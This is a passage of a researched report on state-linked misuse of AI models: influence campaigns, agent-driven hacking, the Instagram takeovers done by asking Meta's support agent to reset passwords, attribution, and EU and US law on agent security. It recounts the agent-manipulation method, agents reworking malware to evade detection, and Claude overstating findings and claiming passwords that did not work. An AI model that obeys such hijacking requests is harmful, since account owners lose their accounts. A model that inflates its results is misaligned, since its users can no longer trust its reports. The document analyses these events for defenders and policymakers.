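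The campaign's widest success began in Peru. According to the operatives' memos, they posed as a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one school had held such an event. A Polish outlet then covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera (NPR, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026).

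The press coverage confirms that the event took place, but the claim that the operatives arranged it comes from their own memos. They had reason to impress their superiors, and OpenAI found that in other cases they had taken credit for events they did not cause.

OpenAI did not name a sponsor. The users wrote mostly in Russian and apparently worked from Russia, using VPNs because OpenAI does not offer its service there. They asked about Politology, a successor to the influence operations of the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. That suggests a connection, but they could also have been researching a rival.

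### Seven invented journalists

The operators of the Iranian campaign, "Bogus Bylines", invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and draft pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles published under these names in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Most were about the war between the United States and Iran. The outlets were small or medium-sized, although one had nearly two million Facebook followers.

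How impressive this is depends on the outlet. NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists in the Middle East Monitor, a London-based site, which later took down their author pages. One invented journalist also posted on Daily Kos, a progressive American site, but in a community section where anyone can publish without staff review, so the post does not show that an editor was fooled.

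The operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI thought the whole campaign looked like the work of a firm for hire but could not identify the firm. The accounts seemed to originate in Iran, but OpenAI has not shown that the Iranian state was the client.

### Ratings of 4 and 5

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020, before joining the company. Its six steps describe how far a campaign has spread:

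1. It stays on one platform, and no other community picks it up.
2. It spreads to new communities on one platform, or runs on several platforms without doing so.
3. It spreads to new communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media outside social networks carry it.
5. Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

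The Russian campaign scored a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. Johnson reports that few earlier campaigns had scored above 2. An earlier campaign that spread false claims about leaked ChatGPT user data scored a 1 because OpenAI found it on only one platform, with almost no engagement. OpenAI put the public part of another campaign, which ran a supposed news account called Focus Lens News, at the low end of 2. The account had 17,000 followers, but it had probably belonged to someone else before the campaign took it over.

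The scale measures how far a story travels and who repeats it, not how many people believe it, so a rating of 5 can rest on the reaction of one politician. The Iranian articles were rated 4 because they appeared in established outlets, though they often drew little response from readers. The ratings also do not reflect how much AI contributed, so a campaign that fooled a school with a forged letter would get the same rating if a person had written every word.

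### Coding agents as hackers

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations two months earlier. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) reports that the attackers breached only a small number of them. According to The Verge's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI model Claude once again*, Anthropic said that 80% to 90% of the attack was automated.

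That percentage counts every step of the attack equally, so an agent that examines a thousand machines adds far more to it than a person who decides which company to attack. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

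Security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as server addresses, that would let other defenders look for the same attackers. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than other users could. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people to get open models regulated out of existence. Meta published open models, so it had its own interest in how they were regulated.

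LeCun's charge is about Anthropic's motives, and even if it is correct, Anthropic's account could still be true. The missing traces are a more serious problem, because without them outsiders could not test how automated the operation was or whether it was linked to China.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, partly addresses the complaint by naming the malware and including technical traces. Its main espionage case involves a group whose activity fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers.

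This group used AI for tasks from finding targets to sorting stolen data. When security products detected its malware, agents altered it until the products no longer detected it. People stepped in mostly to adjust the agents' instructions. The group stole mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Microsoft's researchers had described one of its methods, an attack on hotel guests, in July 2026, which supports at least that part of the account.

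The group found camera services with faulty authorization checks and gained access to victims' live video. The same kind of fault let strangers into Instagram accounts through Meta's support agent. Hackers who use AI to look for such faults in one company's service could presumably do the same with another company's support agent.

Anthropic also mentions a hacktivist who attacked several victims using stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a paid AI service on a customer's account. The company judged that a campaign like this would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. If that is right, a state could get much more from unskilled volunteers than it does now, without sending officers to help them, though this case doesn't show that any state has done so.

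### Surveillance and routine propaganda

Governments also use these models to watch people. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes a consultant to Mali's national security authorities who, working alone, built a system that collects data from mobile operators and compiles dossiers on individuals. A Chinese office that gathers intelligence on religious affairs used an AI assistant to replace "many teams of analysts" and produce thousands of investigations a month. Iranian users had Claude build a browser extension that collected the identities of social network users.

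Other uses are closer to routine office work. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, the propaganda researcher Renée DiResta (2026) writes that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to help write the principles that guide their influence campaigns and to help plan the funeral of Iran's Supreme Leader. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to produce articles.

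### Does AI add reach, or only scale and fluency?

OpenAI reported in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) that the operations it had stopped gained no significant audience from its services. Nimmo explained that AI helps produce more text and better translations but does not solve the main problem, getting the text in front of people in a credible way (KQED, *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*).

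The Russian campaign's rating of 5 is weak evidence against this view. AI generated only a minority of its material. The campaign spread by impersonating officials and hiring real researchers, and Russians linked to Prigozhin's Internet Research Agency had run a similar front in 2020, posing as an independent news outlet. OpenAI said that both 2026 operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

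The Iranian campaign is better evidence that AI can extend an operation's reach. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the operators write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. Editors judge submissions partly by how they read, so better English can win a writer an otherwise unreachable audience. The same operators' social media comments, presumably just as fluent, went almost unnoticed.

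This comparison is incomplete, though, because nobody has published how many pitches editors rejected or tested whether they would have accepted the same articles in clumsier English. Editors could have corrected poor grammar in a piece whose argument they liked.

Scale may matter more in espionage and surveillance, because nobody has to be persuaded. An office that can investigate thousands of people a month poses a different threat from one that can investigate a hundred, even if each investigation is no better. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* concludes that AI almost certainly improved Iran's wartime tactics without changing the logic of its strategy. It cautions that Iran's internet blackouts leave large gaps in what outsiders can observe.

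### What the companies miss and what they leave out

A provider cannot see where a text goes once the user copies it elsewhere. OpenAI banned accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin media outlet. The accounts had generated posts in several languages and drafted proposals for covert operations in Africa. The posts later appeared on Telegram and X, but OpenAI could not confirm how they got there, The Record reported.

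Users also divide their work among several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes this as increasingly common, and the 2026 report of the same title gives the example of a Chinese influence operator. An operation may therefore survive a ban by one company. A year after OpenAI exposed it, the group behind "Stop News" returned and used other companies' tools to make videos, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025).

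The largest gap in company reports is the use of models that people download and run themselves. Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024) raised the possibility that attackers were relying on open-source tools. A professional service that fears exposure has the strongest reason to use such models, so the published cases probably overrepresent careless operators.

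The companies choose which cases to publish, and this skews the picture in another direction. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. These cases can show that a state-linked group did something with AI, but not how often such groups do it or how often they fail.

The rise from ratings of 1 and 2 to ratings of 4 and 5 is not a measured trend either. The 2026 campaigns may have been more ambitious than earlier ones, but OpenAI could connect a school event in Peru with a group in Russia only because someone in that group had used ChatGPT to write about the event. An equally successful campaign whose staff wrote their memos in an ordinary word processor could have received a low rating or escaped notice.

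The companies also have a commercial interest in these reports. Catching spies makes a provider look responsible, and describing how much its model did for them advertises the model. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI was "not a neutral party" when it exposed Chinese campaigns against American data centres in June 2026, since it was raising money to build them. But OpenAI passed up an easy opportunity to exaggerate. It rated those campaigns only 1 and 2, and did not claim that foreign propaganda was driving American opposition to data centres.

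## Attributing an attack made through an AI agent

OpenAI and Anthropic could link some accounts to governments because the users stayed for weeks or months and typed details of their jobs into the chat. Someone who gets another company's support agent to reset a password is harder to identify because they may write three sentences and never return, although the company that runs the agent may have a full record of the conversation.

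Attribution involves three questions: which computer and which person carried out the attack, whether that person worked for a state, and whether the state is responsible for the attack under international law. Answering one doesn't settle the others. Police can arrest a volunteer without learning who chose the targets, and a court can accept that a government armed a group without holding the government responsible for what the group did.

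### The usual evidence

Attackers normally need servers to send commands or receive stolen data. Investigators look up who rented a server, who else used it and whether it turned up in an earlier attack. Attackers also need software, and programmers reuse their own code, leave notes in their own language and work during local office hours. Investigators can therefore use malware to link one break-in to another and suggest the region where its programmers work.

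Teams also have habits, such as picking similar victims, moving through networks in the same order and repeating their mistakes. Payments can lead to an individual. Prosecutors in the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR) case relied partly on the fact that the man behind the alias "Cyber_1ce_Killer" paid for the group's attack subscriptions.

Connecting a person with a government usually takes more than technical traces. Intelligence services intercept messages, recruit informants and break into the attackers' own computers. In January 2018 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant and the television programme Nieuwsuur reported that Dutch intelligence had entered the network of Cozy Bear, the Russian team also known as Midnight Blizzard, in 2014. It had used a security camera near the team's office to watch the hackers come and go. Governments rarely publish such evidence, because that would reveal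 how they got it.

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree. How far investigators reduce their uncertainty depends on their skill, time and access, and partly on the political stakes.

### What an attack in plain language leaves behind

The Instagram method left few of these traces. The attackers wrote no malware and needed no server of their own, because Meta's assistant did the work on Meta's computers. A VPN disguised where they connected from. The address of the mailbox in the hackers' video would not identify the person using it, because the mailbox was public and apparently anyone could open it. TechCrunch was able to check it for *Instagram accounts hacked using Meta AI* for the same reason.

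The wording is also weak evidence. The request that 404 Media quoted from one video is a few short sentences with blanks for the username and the new address, so a Persian speaker in Tehran and a teenager in Ohio could send Meta the same text. Attackers who write their own request can have a language model rewrite it, which would remove slips like the Slavic word that gave away who wrote the Burke Institute's material. The method also required almost no skill, so investigators can't narrow the search to a few highly skilled teams.

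Conversation logs can make up for some of this. After an ordinary break-in, investigators reconstruct events from traces on the victim's machines, and the intruder may have erased some of them. An AI agent's operator can store failed and successful attempts, along with the time, the connection, the device, the address the customer supplied and each tool request the model made. The attacker normally cannot delete that record. Meta evidently recorded the resets, since it could count them, but it has not said whether it kept the conversations.

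Such logs would be most useful for linking requests. If someone used the same device to request the Obama White House account and a string of four-letter usernames that evening, they were probably selling usernames. If their other requests were all for the accounts of military officials, a political operation would be more likely. The earliest requests matter most, because few people can have known the method then. GigaLaw's *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts*, which summarizes a New York Times report, dates the discovery of the bug to March and credits it to a group of hackers.

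Some attackers may have left video evidence as well as text. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* relays a claim by the site The CyberSec Guru that attackers passed Meta's automated identity check with AI-generated videos made from the owners' public photographs. If Meta kept those videos, the company whose software generated them might be able to identify the customer who ordered them.

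A log of a conversation with an AI agent does not identify the person behind it. An investigator who traces the connection may reach a VPN company that keeps no records or is in a country that ignores foreign requests. Even the attacker's name would not show who, if anyone, was paying them. Outsiders also have to rely on what the AI company chooses to release.

### Who defaced the two accounts?

The pro-Iranian posts could have come from an Iranian state operation, volunteers who sympathize with Iran, or account thieves who used political images for attention or cover. No government appears to have publicly accused anyone in the six months since. Reuters could not identify or reach the hackers in the first days. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to users on 12 June, refers only to an "unauthorized party".

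| Explanation | Likely targets | Likely use of the method | Likely behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state operation | Officials, soldiers and journalists | Early and quietly, before the method became known | A known persona claims credit, or stolen messages appear |
| Volunteers | Any well-known American account they can get into | Soon after instructions spread | Boasts under a little-known name |
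| Account thieves | Short usernames, plus a few famous accounts as trophies | As often as possible while it works | Sales, with the trophies as advertising |

The best evidence for a state operation is the choice of John Bentivegna, the top enlisted member of the Space Force, as a target. A prankster looking for famous names would hardly think of him, but he would interest someone following the war, in which Iranian hackers had already threatened Marines by text message. The "Hanoi Hannah" recording from the Vietnam War also suits wartime propaganda. But only the successful attempts are visible. Someone who tried dozens of military accounts would have got into whichever ones lacked multi-factor authentication, so Bentivegna may not have been carefully chosen.

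The timing is evidence against state involvement. Meta dates the first thefts to 17 April, but both known defacements happened on 31 May, when instructions were circulating on Telegram. An intelligence service that already had the method would have had six weeks of wartime to use it on better targets. One that learned it from Telegram would have had no advantage over anyone else. FDD's *Pro-Iran Hackers Outsmart Meta AI Chatbot, Access High-Profile Accounts* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, points out that intruders could post subtle messages that seem to come from the owner, whereas these posts were obviously not Bentivegna's.

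Journalists disagree even about the language of the warning to American troops. Air Force Times describes the caption as Arabic, while Task & Purpose describes it as Farsi, the main language of Iran. The two languages use nearly the same script, so a reporter could confuse them, but anyone who reads both could identify the language from a screenshot. Arabic would fit a sympathizer in Iraq or Lebanon somewhat better than one in Iran, though Iranian state media also publish in Arabic. Most American soldiers can't read either language, so both are strange choices for frightening them.

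Other posts look more like the work of young people who spend a lot of time on Instagram. One showed the *Game of Thrones* character Jon Snow with Arabic text naming an "Abu Al-Ahmar Army" and a line that Air Force Times translated as "ban the accounts of the haters", which concerns a quarrel between Instagram users rather than the war. None of the news reports connects the army's name with a known group. The same picture of Imam Ali, a revered figure in Shia Islam, appeared on both accounts, which suggests that one person or group defaced both. Iran also had enthusiastic propagandists who needed no hacking skill, such as the young Iranians, mentioned by CNN, whose AI-generated Lego videos mocking President Trump went viral.

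The evidence for a trade in stolen names is now much stronger than the sellers' boasts. According to The Star's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026), which carries the New York Times's reporting on internal Meta documents, roughly 34,000 accounts were affected. Attackers breached 20,000 of them, and took and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. More than one in six breached accounts therefore lost its name, while only two are known to have carried political messages. Two of the stolen names were reportedly worth over $1 million together, according to The Decoder. Newsweek's *Instagram Hack Includes Obama White House Account* quotes an owner of several rare names, who described hackers "stealing rare handles left and right".

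The other breached accounts, more than 16,000 of them, kept their names. Some thieves may have run out of time or found nothing worth selling, and other intruders may have wanted private messages, as a spy would. The published numbers aren't detailed enough to tell whether an intruder gave up on a theft or found the information they wanted.

Thieves also had a reason not to deface a White House page, because the news coverage would push Meta to close the method they made money from. By 31 May, however, the instructions were spreading and the method was losing its value, and a famous hijacked account could still advertise a seller. Political images would have worked as cover only if people blamed Iran. Krebs on Security described how the Telegram account that released the video showed the defacements alongside boasts about resale prices, which ruined that cover.

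The defacers may not have used the assistant. Meta disputed that it was used on the Obama White House account. The Decoder dates Meta's emergency fix to the evening of Friday 29 May. If that is right, the defacements on Sunday would have required another way in or an account hijacked earlier, and the Telegram account was probably taking credit for somebody else's work. Meta's notice, which is the better source, gives 31 May as the last day of the bug.

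Some of the press treated the pictures as enough to identify a state operation. IBTimes UK's *Obama White House Instagram Hack* ran a subheading about a "Coordinated Strike on American Accounts" above a paragraph that traced the Space Force takeover to unverified social media chatter. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a state operator was five times as likely as any other user of the method to post these pictures, but that other users outnumbered state operators twenty to one. The odds would still be four to one against a state operation. Publishing a simple method greatly increases the number of other users, which weakens the pictures as evidence of a state.

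The attacker was most likely someone in or near the account-trading channels who either supported Iran or enjoyed pretending to, and the published evidence isn't enough to tell which. A state operation is the least supported of the three explanations, but Meta's logs, the identity of the Telegram account's owner or the payments for stolen names could change that.

### When a state answers in law

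If Iranian sympathizers did deface the accounts, that alone would not make Iran responsible. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of them as binding custom. A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Acts that its officials commit in their official role are attributable to it even when the officials exceed their orders. An attack that intelligence officers carry out in that role behind a front persona is therefore an act of the state.

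Under Article 8, private people's conduct counts as the state's if they act on its instructions, or under its direction or control, when they carry it out. Under Article 11, conduct also counts as the state's if the state later acknowledges and adopts it as its own.

Courts have disagreed about how much control Article 8 requires. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) developed the stricter test in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped select their targets. The court held that this did not make the United States responsible for the contras' abuses, because Nicaragua had not proved that it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The United States was still responsible for its own conduct, including arming and training the rebels.

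In 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, the appeals chamber of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found the effective control test too strict for organized groups. The judges had to decide whether Yugoslavia's role made the war in Bosnia an international one. They held that "overall control" was enough, meaning that a state finances or equips an armed group and also helps to plan or coordinate its military activity, even if it doesn't order each operation. For individuals and unorganized groups, the tribunal still required specific instructions or public approval after the act. The ICJ rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia in 2007, so effective control remains the safer guide to how that court would rule.

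CARR shows how much the choice of test can matter for a directed proxy. If Cyber_1ce_Killer was a GRU officer, which no court has established, his order to publish 30 Ukrainians' passwords was an instruction to carry out a particular act, so Article 8 covers it without any argument about control. The indictment contains no such order for the tampering with two Texas water systems. Paying for the group's tools and advising it on victims would not amount to effective control of those intrusions. It might amount to overall control, if a court accepted that a group run through Telegram was organized enough and that its hacking resembled military activity.

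If a volunteer in Iran learned the Instagram method from Telegram, and the authorities knew and did nothing, neither test of control would make the volunteer's conduct Iran's, because the state did not instruct, direct or control the attack. Article 11 requires far more than public praise. In the classic example, the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the ICJ held in 1980 that the students' original attack was not Iran's act, but that the occupation became one when Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities approved it and decided to continue it. A state broadcaster celebrating the hijacking of an Instagram page would fall well short of that.

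Iran might still have had a duty to stop the volunteer. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the ICJ held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in its waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The court said that states have a general duty not to knowingly allow their territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, treats this duty as binding online, and France, Germany and the Netherlands have taken a similar view. But in 2015 a UN group of government experts listed it only as a voluntary norm, and Britain has argued that states' practice has not yet established a specific binding rule for cyberspace.

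Even on the broader view, the duty applies only if the state knows about the attack and can act, and the attack risks serious harm to another state. A few hours of unwanted pictures probably don't cause harm that serious. A state that breaches the duty is responsible only for its own failure to act, which is usually a lesser responsibility than for the attack itself. The duty falls on the state whose territory the attacker uses, so Iran would not owe it if the Arabic captions came from a sympathizer in Baghdad or Birmingham.

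Even if Tehran fully controlled the operation, it would still be unclear which rule the defacement broke. Unlawful intervention in another state's affairs requires coercion, and taunting soldiers on Instagram does not coerce anyone. States disagree about whether a minor intrusion can violate sovereignty without coercion. The United States and Iran were also at war, and the laws of war generally permit propaganda aimed at enemy troops. Tampering with a water system would raise much more serious legal questions.

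### Naming a state on probable evidence

Governments can accuse a state publicly without meeting a court's standard of proof. Supporters argue that victims need warnings while the attacks continue, and that allies can't coordinate sanctions against an unnamed culprit. Waiting also benefits states that hide their involvement. France took ten years to blame the GRU publicly for the sabotage of TV5Monde, and by then the accusation could do little for the victim. Officials can state how confident they are, as Britain did in 2018 when it described the GRU as "almost certainly" responsible for a list of attacks.

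The evidence that naming attackers changes their behaviour is mixed. The United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking in May 2014, and FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had been falling since the middle of 2014. China was also reorganizing its armed forces then, so the indictment may not have caused the decline. Any effect on Russia is harder to see. The US indicted twelve GRU officers in July 2018, and in October 2020 it charged six, including Anatoliy Kovalev, who was also one of the twelve. The later charges covered a mass defacement of Georgian websites in 2019, more than a year after the first indictment.

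Critics of early attribution point to false flags, clues that an attacker plants to incriminate somebody else. During the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, malware called Olympic Destroyer disabled the organizers' computers. Part of the program's file header matched malware by Lazarus, a North Korean group. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky showed that the header did not fit the way the rest of the program had been built, so someone had copied it there. In 2020, US prosecutors charged officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with the attack. Kaspersky could expose the forgery by comparing the header with the rest of the code. Investigators of a hijacked Instagram page have no code to examine, and an attacker can plant a false clue there with only a picture from the web and a translated caption.

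Current events can also cast suspicion on someone without any planted clue. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into US military computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders were two teenagers in California and an Israeli hacker, Ehud Tenenbaum. The Instagram case also involved a simple method, a military victim and a war that suggested an obvious suspect.

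A wrong accusation can embarrass a government and lead it to break international law. A state may respond to a wrongful act with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal. If it targets the wrong culprit, its response may itself be unlawful. In wartime, a mistake could also be used to justify escalation. An accusation can help the attackers too, by presenting a minor defacement as an enemy operation.

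Florian Egloff and Max Smeets, in *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2021), conclude that governments should decide case by case, weighing the quality of the evidence against diplomatic and legal consequences. How long a government can wait depends on the harm. An intruder who can change the settings of a water plant may return the next day, so a warning that names a probable sponsor is worth some risk of error. Meta removed the Instagram posts within hours, so the Space Force lost little by declining to name anyone.

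## What the law asks of companies that deploy agents

Meta's legal duties over the Instagram takeovers are largely the same whether the attackers were thieves, volunteers or spies. The duties come from laws on personal data, online platforms, network security and consumer protection, most of which are older than customer-facing agents. Neither the European Union nor the United States has a statute specifically on the security of these agents.

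### Personal data in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and covers almost any support agent that handles data about people in the EU. Article 32 requires companies to protect that data with security "appropriate to the risk", taking into account what is technically possible and the cost. The article does not prescribe an authorization check. In December 2023, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organization that held the data has to prove it was adequate.

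Article 33 of the GDPR gives a company 72 hours after it becomes aware of a breach to tell the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the company to tell the people affected without undue delay. A supplier that handles data for another company must alert that company to a breach. So after the theft of Drift's tokens, each EU company that used the chat agent had to decide whether to notify. Fines for breaking these articles can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring companies to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches.

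Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises Meta, whose EU headquarters is in Dublin. In December 2024 it fined the company €251 million over a flaw in Facebook's code that had exposed about 29 million accounts in 2018. Of that, €240 million was for failing to build data protection into the product, as Article 25 of the GDPR requires.

The commission also investigates what a platform's own AI does. In February 2026 it opened an inquiry into sexualized images that the Grok model had apparently created and published through X's @Grok account, according to *Irish Data Protection Commission opens investigation into X* (2026), a notice on the website of Malta's data protection authority (IDPC).

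### Platforms, networks and apps in the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Instagram. Article 34 requires them to assess "systemic risks", such as threats to elections and public security, every year and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must consider deliberate manipulation of the service. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective measures against the risks they find.

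Regulators have begun to enforce the DSA against Meta, though not over account security. On 29 April 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that the company had failed to assess and reduce the risk of children under 13 using its services (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026). A week later, the Irish media regulator opened two cases about recommendation feeds and interface design (Brandstätter, *Meta under two Irish DSA probes over recommenders, interface design*, 2026). Meta denied any breach. It could be fined up to 6% of its turnover (Coimisiún na Meán, *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*).

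Article 12 of the DSA is more directly relevant to support agents. It requires online intermediaries of any size to offer users a way to contact them that does not rely solely on automated tools, so a social network can't make an AI agent the only source of help. The rule does not apply to an airline or a shop that only sells its own products.

NIS2, the EU's network security directive, covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including energy companies, airlines, hospitals and social networks. Article 21 requires them to manage security risks, including through access control and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication. Article 23 requires them to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice. As a directive, NIS2 binds companies only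 through national laws, which governments had to pass by October 2024. Ireland was among the countries that missed the deadline.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices sold in the EU, including the remote services that an app needs to work. Its main security requirements start on 11 December 2027, but the reporting rules in Article 14 have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to warn the authorities and 72 hours to send details. Its final report is due 14 days after a fix is available.

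### The AI Act

Most of the security requirements in the EU's AI Act apply only to systems classed as high-risk. Article 15 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15*) calls for measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which would include prompt injection. These requirements are not in force yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026, to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

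Most support agents will remain outside Article 15 even then. The European Commission's *AI Act* includes scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan among its examples of high-risk uses, so a bank's agent might count as high-risk if it helped to assess borrowers. Password resets are not on the list, and the Act expressly exempts biometric systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a selfie check.

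The Instagram fault would also fit Article 15 poorly. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) attributes unintended changes in a model's output to problems with the model, its inputs or its training data. Meta says the tool worked as intended and the fault was in separate code.

Some lighter duties apply to ordinary support agents. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers of such systems to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) notes that the July changes did not change that date. Article 4 requires companies to support their staff's understanding of AI. Before July they had to "ensure" it, which lawmakers decided was too heavy a burden for smaller firms.

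National authorities received their enforcement powers on the same day in August, but each can use them only once its government has set it up, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The amended law also lets the Commission's AI Office order companies under its direct supervision to explain their AI systems and preserve data.

### Breach notices and consumer protection in the United States

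Every US state has a law requiring companies to tell residents about breaches of certain personal data. Maine gives companies 30 days, while Nebraska sets no deadline in days but forbids unreasonable delay. Many of these laws cover a username and password that open an online account. Meta sent notices after the Instagram thefts, although a company could argue that nobody had "acquired" a password, since the thieves set new passwords and never learned the old ones.

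Claim Depot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) reports that Meta also notified California and Vermont. California requires a company to file its notice with the attorney general only if more than 500 residents are affected. At the rate in Maine and Nebraska, California would have roughly 800 victims, which is above that threshold. The headline is probably wrong to describe all 20,225 people as U.S. users, because Maine's form covers everyone affected, wherever they live.

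At the federal level, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that harm. An appeals court confirmed in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) that poor data security can meet this test.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has dealt with a similar case. In 2009 intruders got into Twitter's administrative tools, and one used Barack Obama's account to offer his followers a chance to win free petrol. The FTC accused Twitter of misleading users about its security, and Twitter settled by agreeing to a security programme with regular outside audits.

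The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair practice, but it can seek penalties if the company breaks an earlier order. Meta has been under such an order since 2020, when it paid $5 billion over its handling of Facebook users' data. The order requires a privacy review of every new or modified product before launch, including on Instagram. If Meta skipped that review for the support tool, or did it carelessly, the commission would have a stronger case.

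State attorneys general enforce their own consumer protection laws. In March 2024, 41 of them asked Meta to deal with account takeovers. The attorneys general of Florida, Illinois, New York and Tennessee wrote the letter, which called for more staff to handle complaints, more investment in prevention and new ways for users to protect their accounts, including multi-step authentication, according to NAAG. The letter was not binding, but in a lawsuit it would be evidence that Meta knew about the problem two years before its agent made takeovers easier.

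States can also obtain very large settlements. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims that it had knowingly failed to protect children, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *AG Brown announces largest Big Tech settlement in history* (2026).

The newest state investigation concerns another Meta agent, Muse, which can connect to a user's other apps. On 23 November 2026 Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced a multi-state inquiry into reports that Muse builds profiles of people and may have shown users strangers' bank balances. MadRobot's *Montana AG leads multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) says Montana will examine whether Meta broke consumer law by failing to keep the product secure. Meta has 30 days to hand over documents, and nothing in the reports has been proved yet. The other states have not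 been named.

### Is a company responsible for what its agent says and does?

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's statements comes from Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel.

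In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and held the company responsible for everything on its website. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

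The decision comes from a small-claims body and does not bind other courts. It also protects a customer who relied on an agent's words. The Instagram account owners did not rely on anything the assistant wrote, and most of them probably did not know the conversation was taking place. They would instead have to show that Meta owed them a duty to keep strangers out of their accounts.

In the United States, Meta might invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This would defeat most claims over the hijackers' posts. It is a poor defence against a claim over the reset itself, because Meta's own system sent the link and the claim has nothing to do with publishing.

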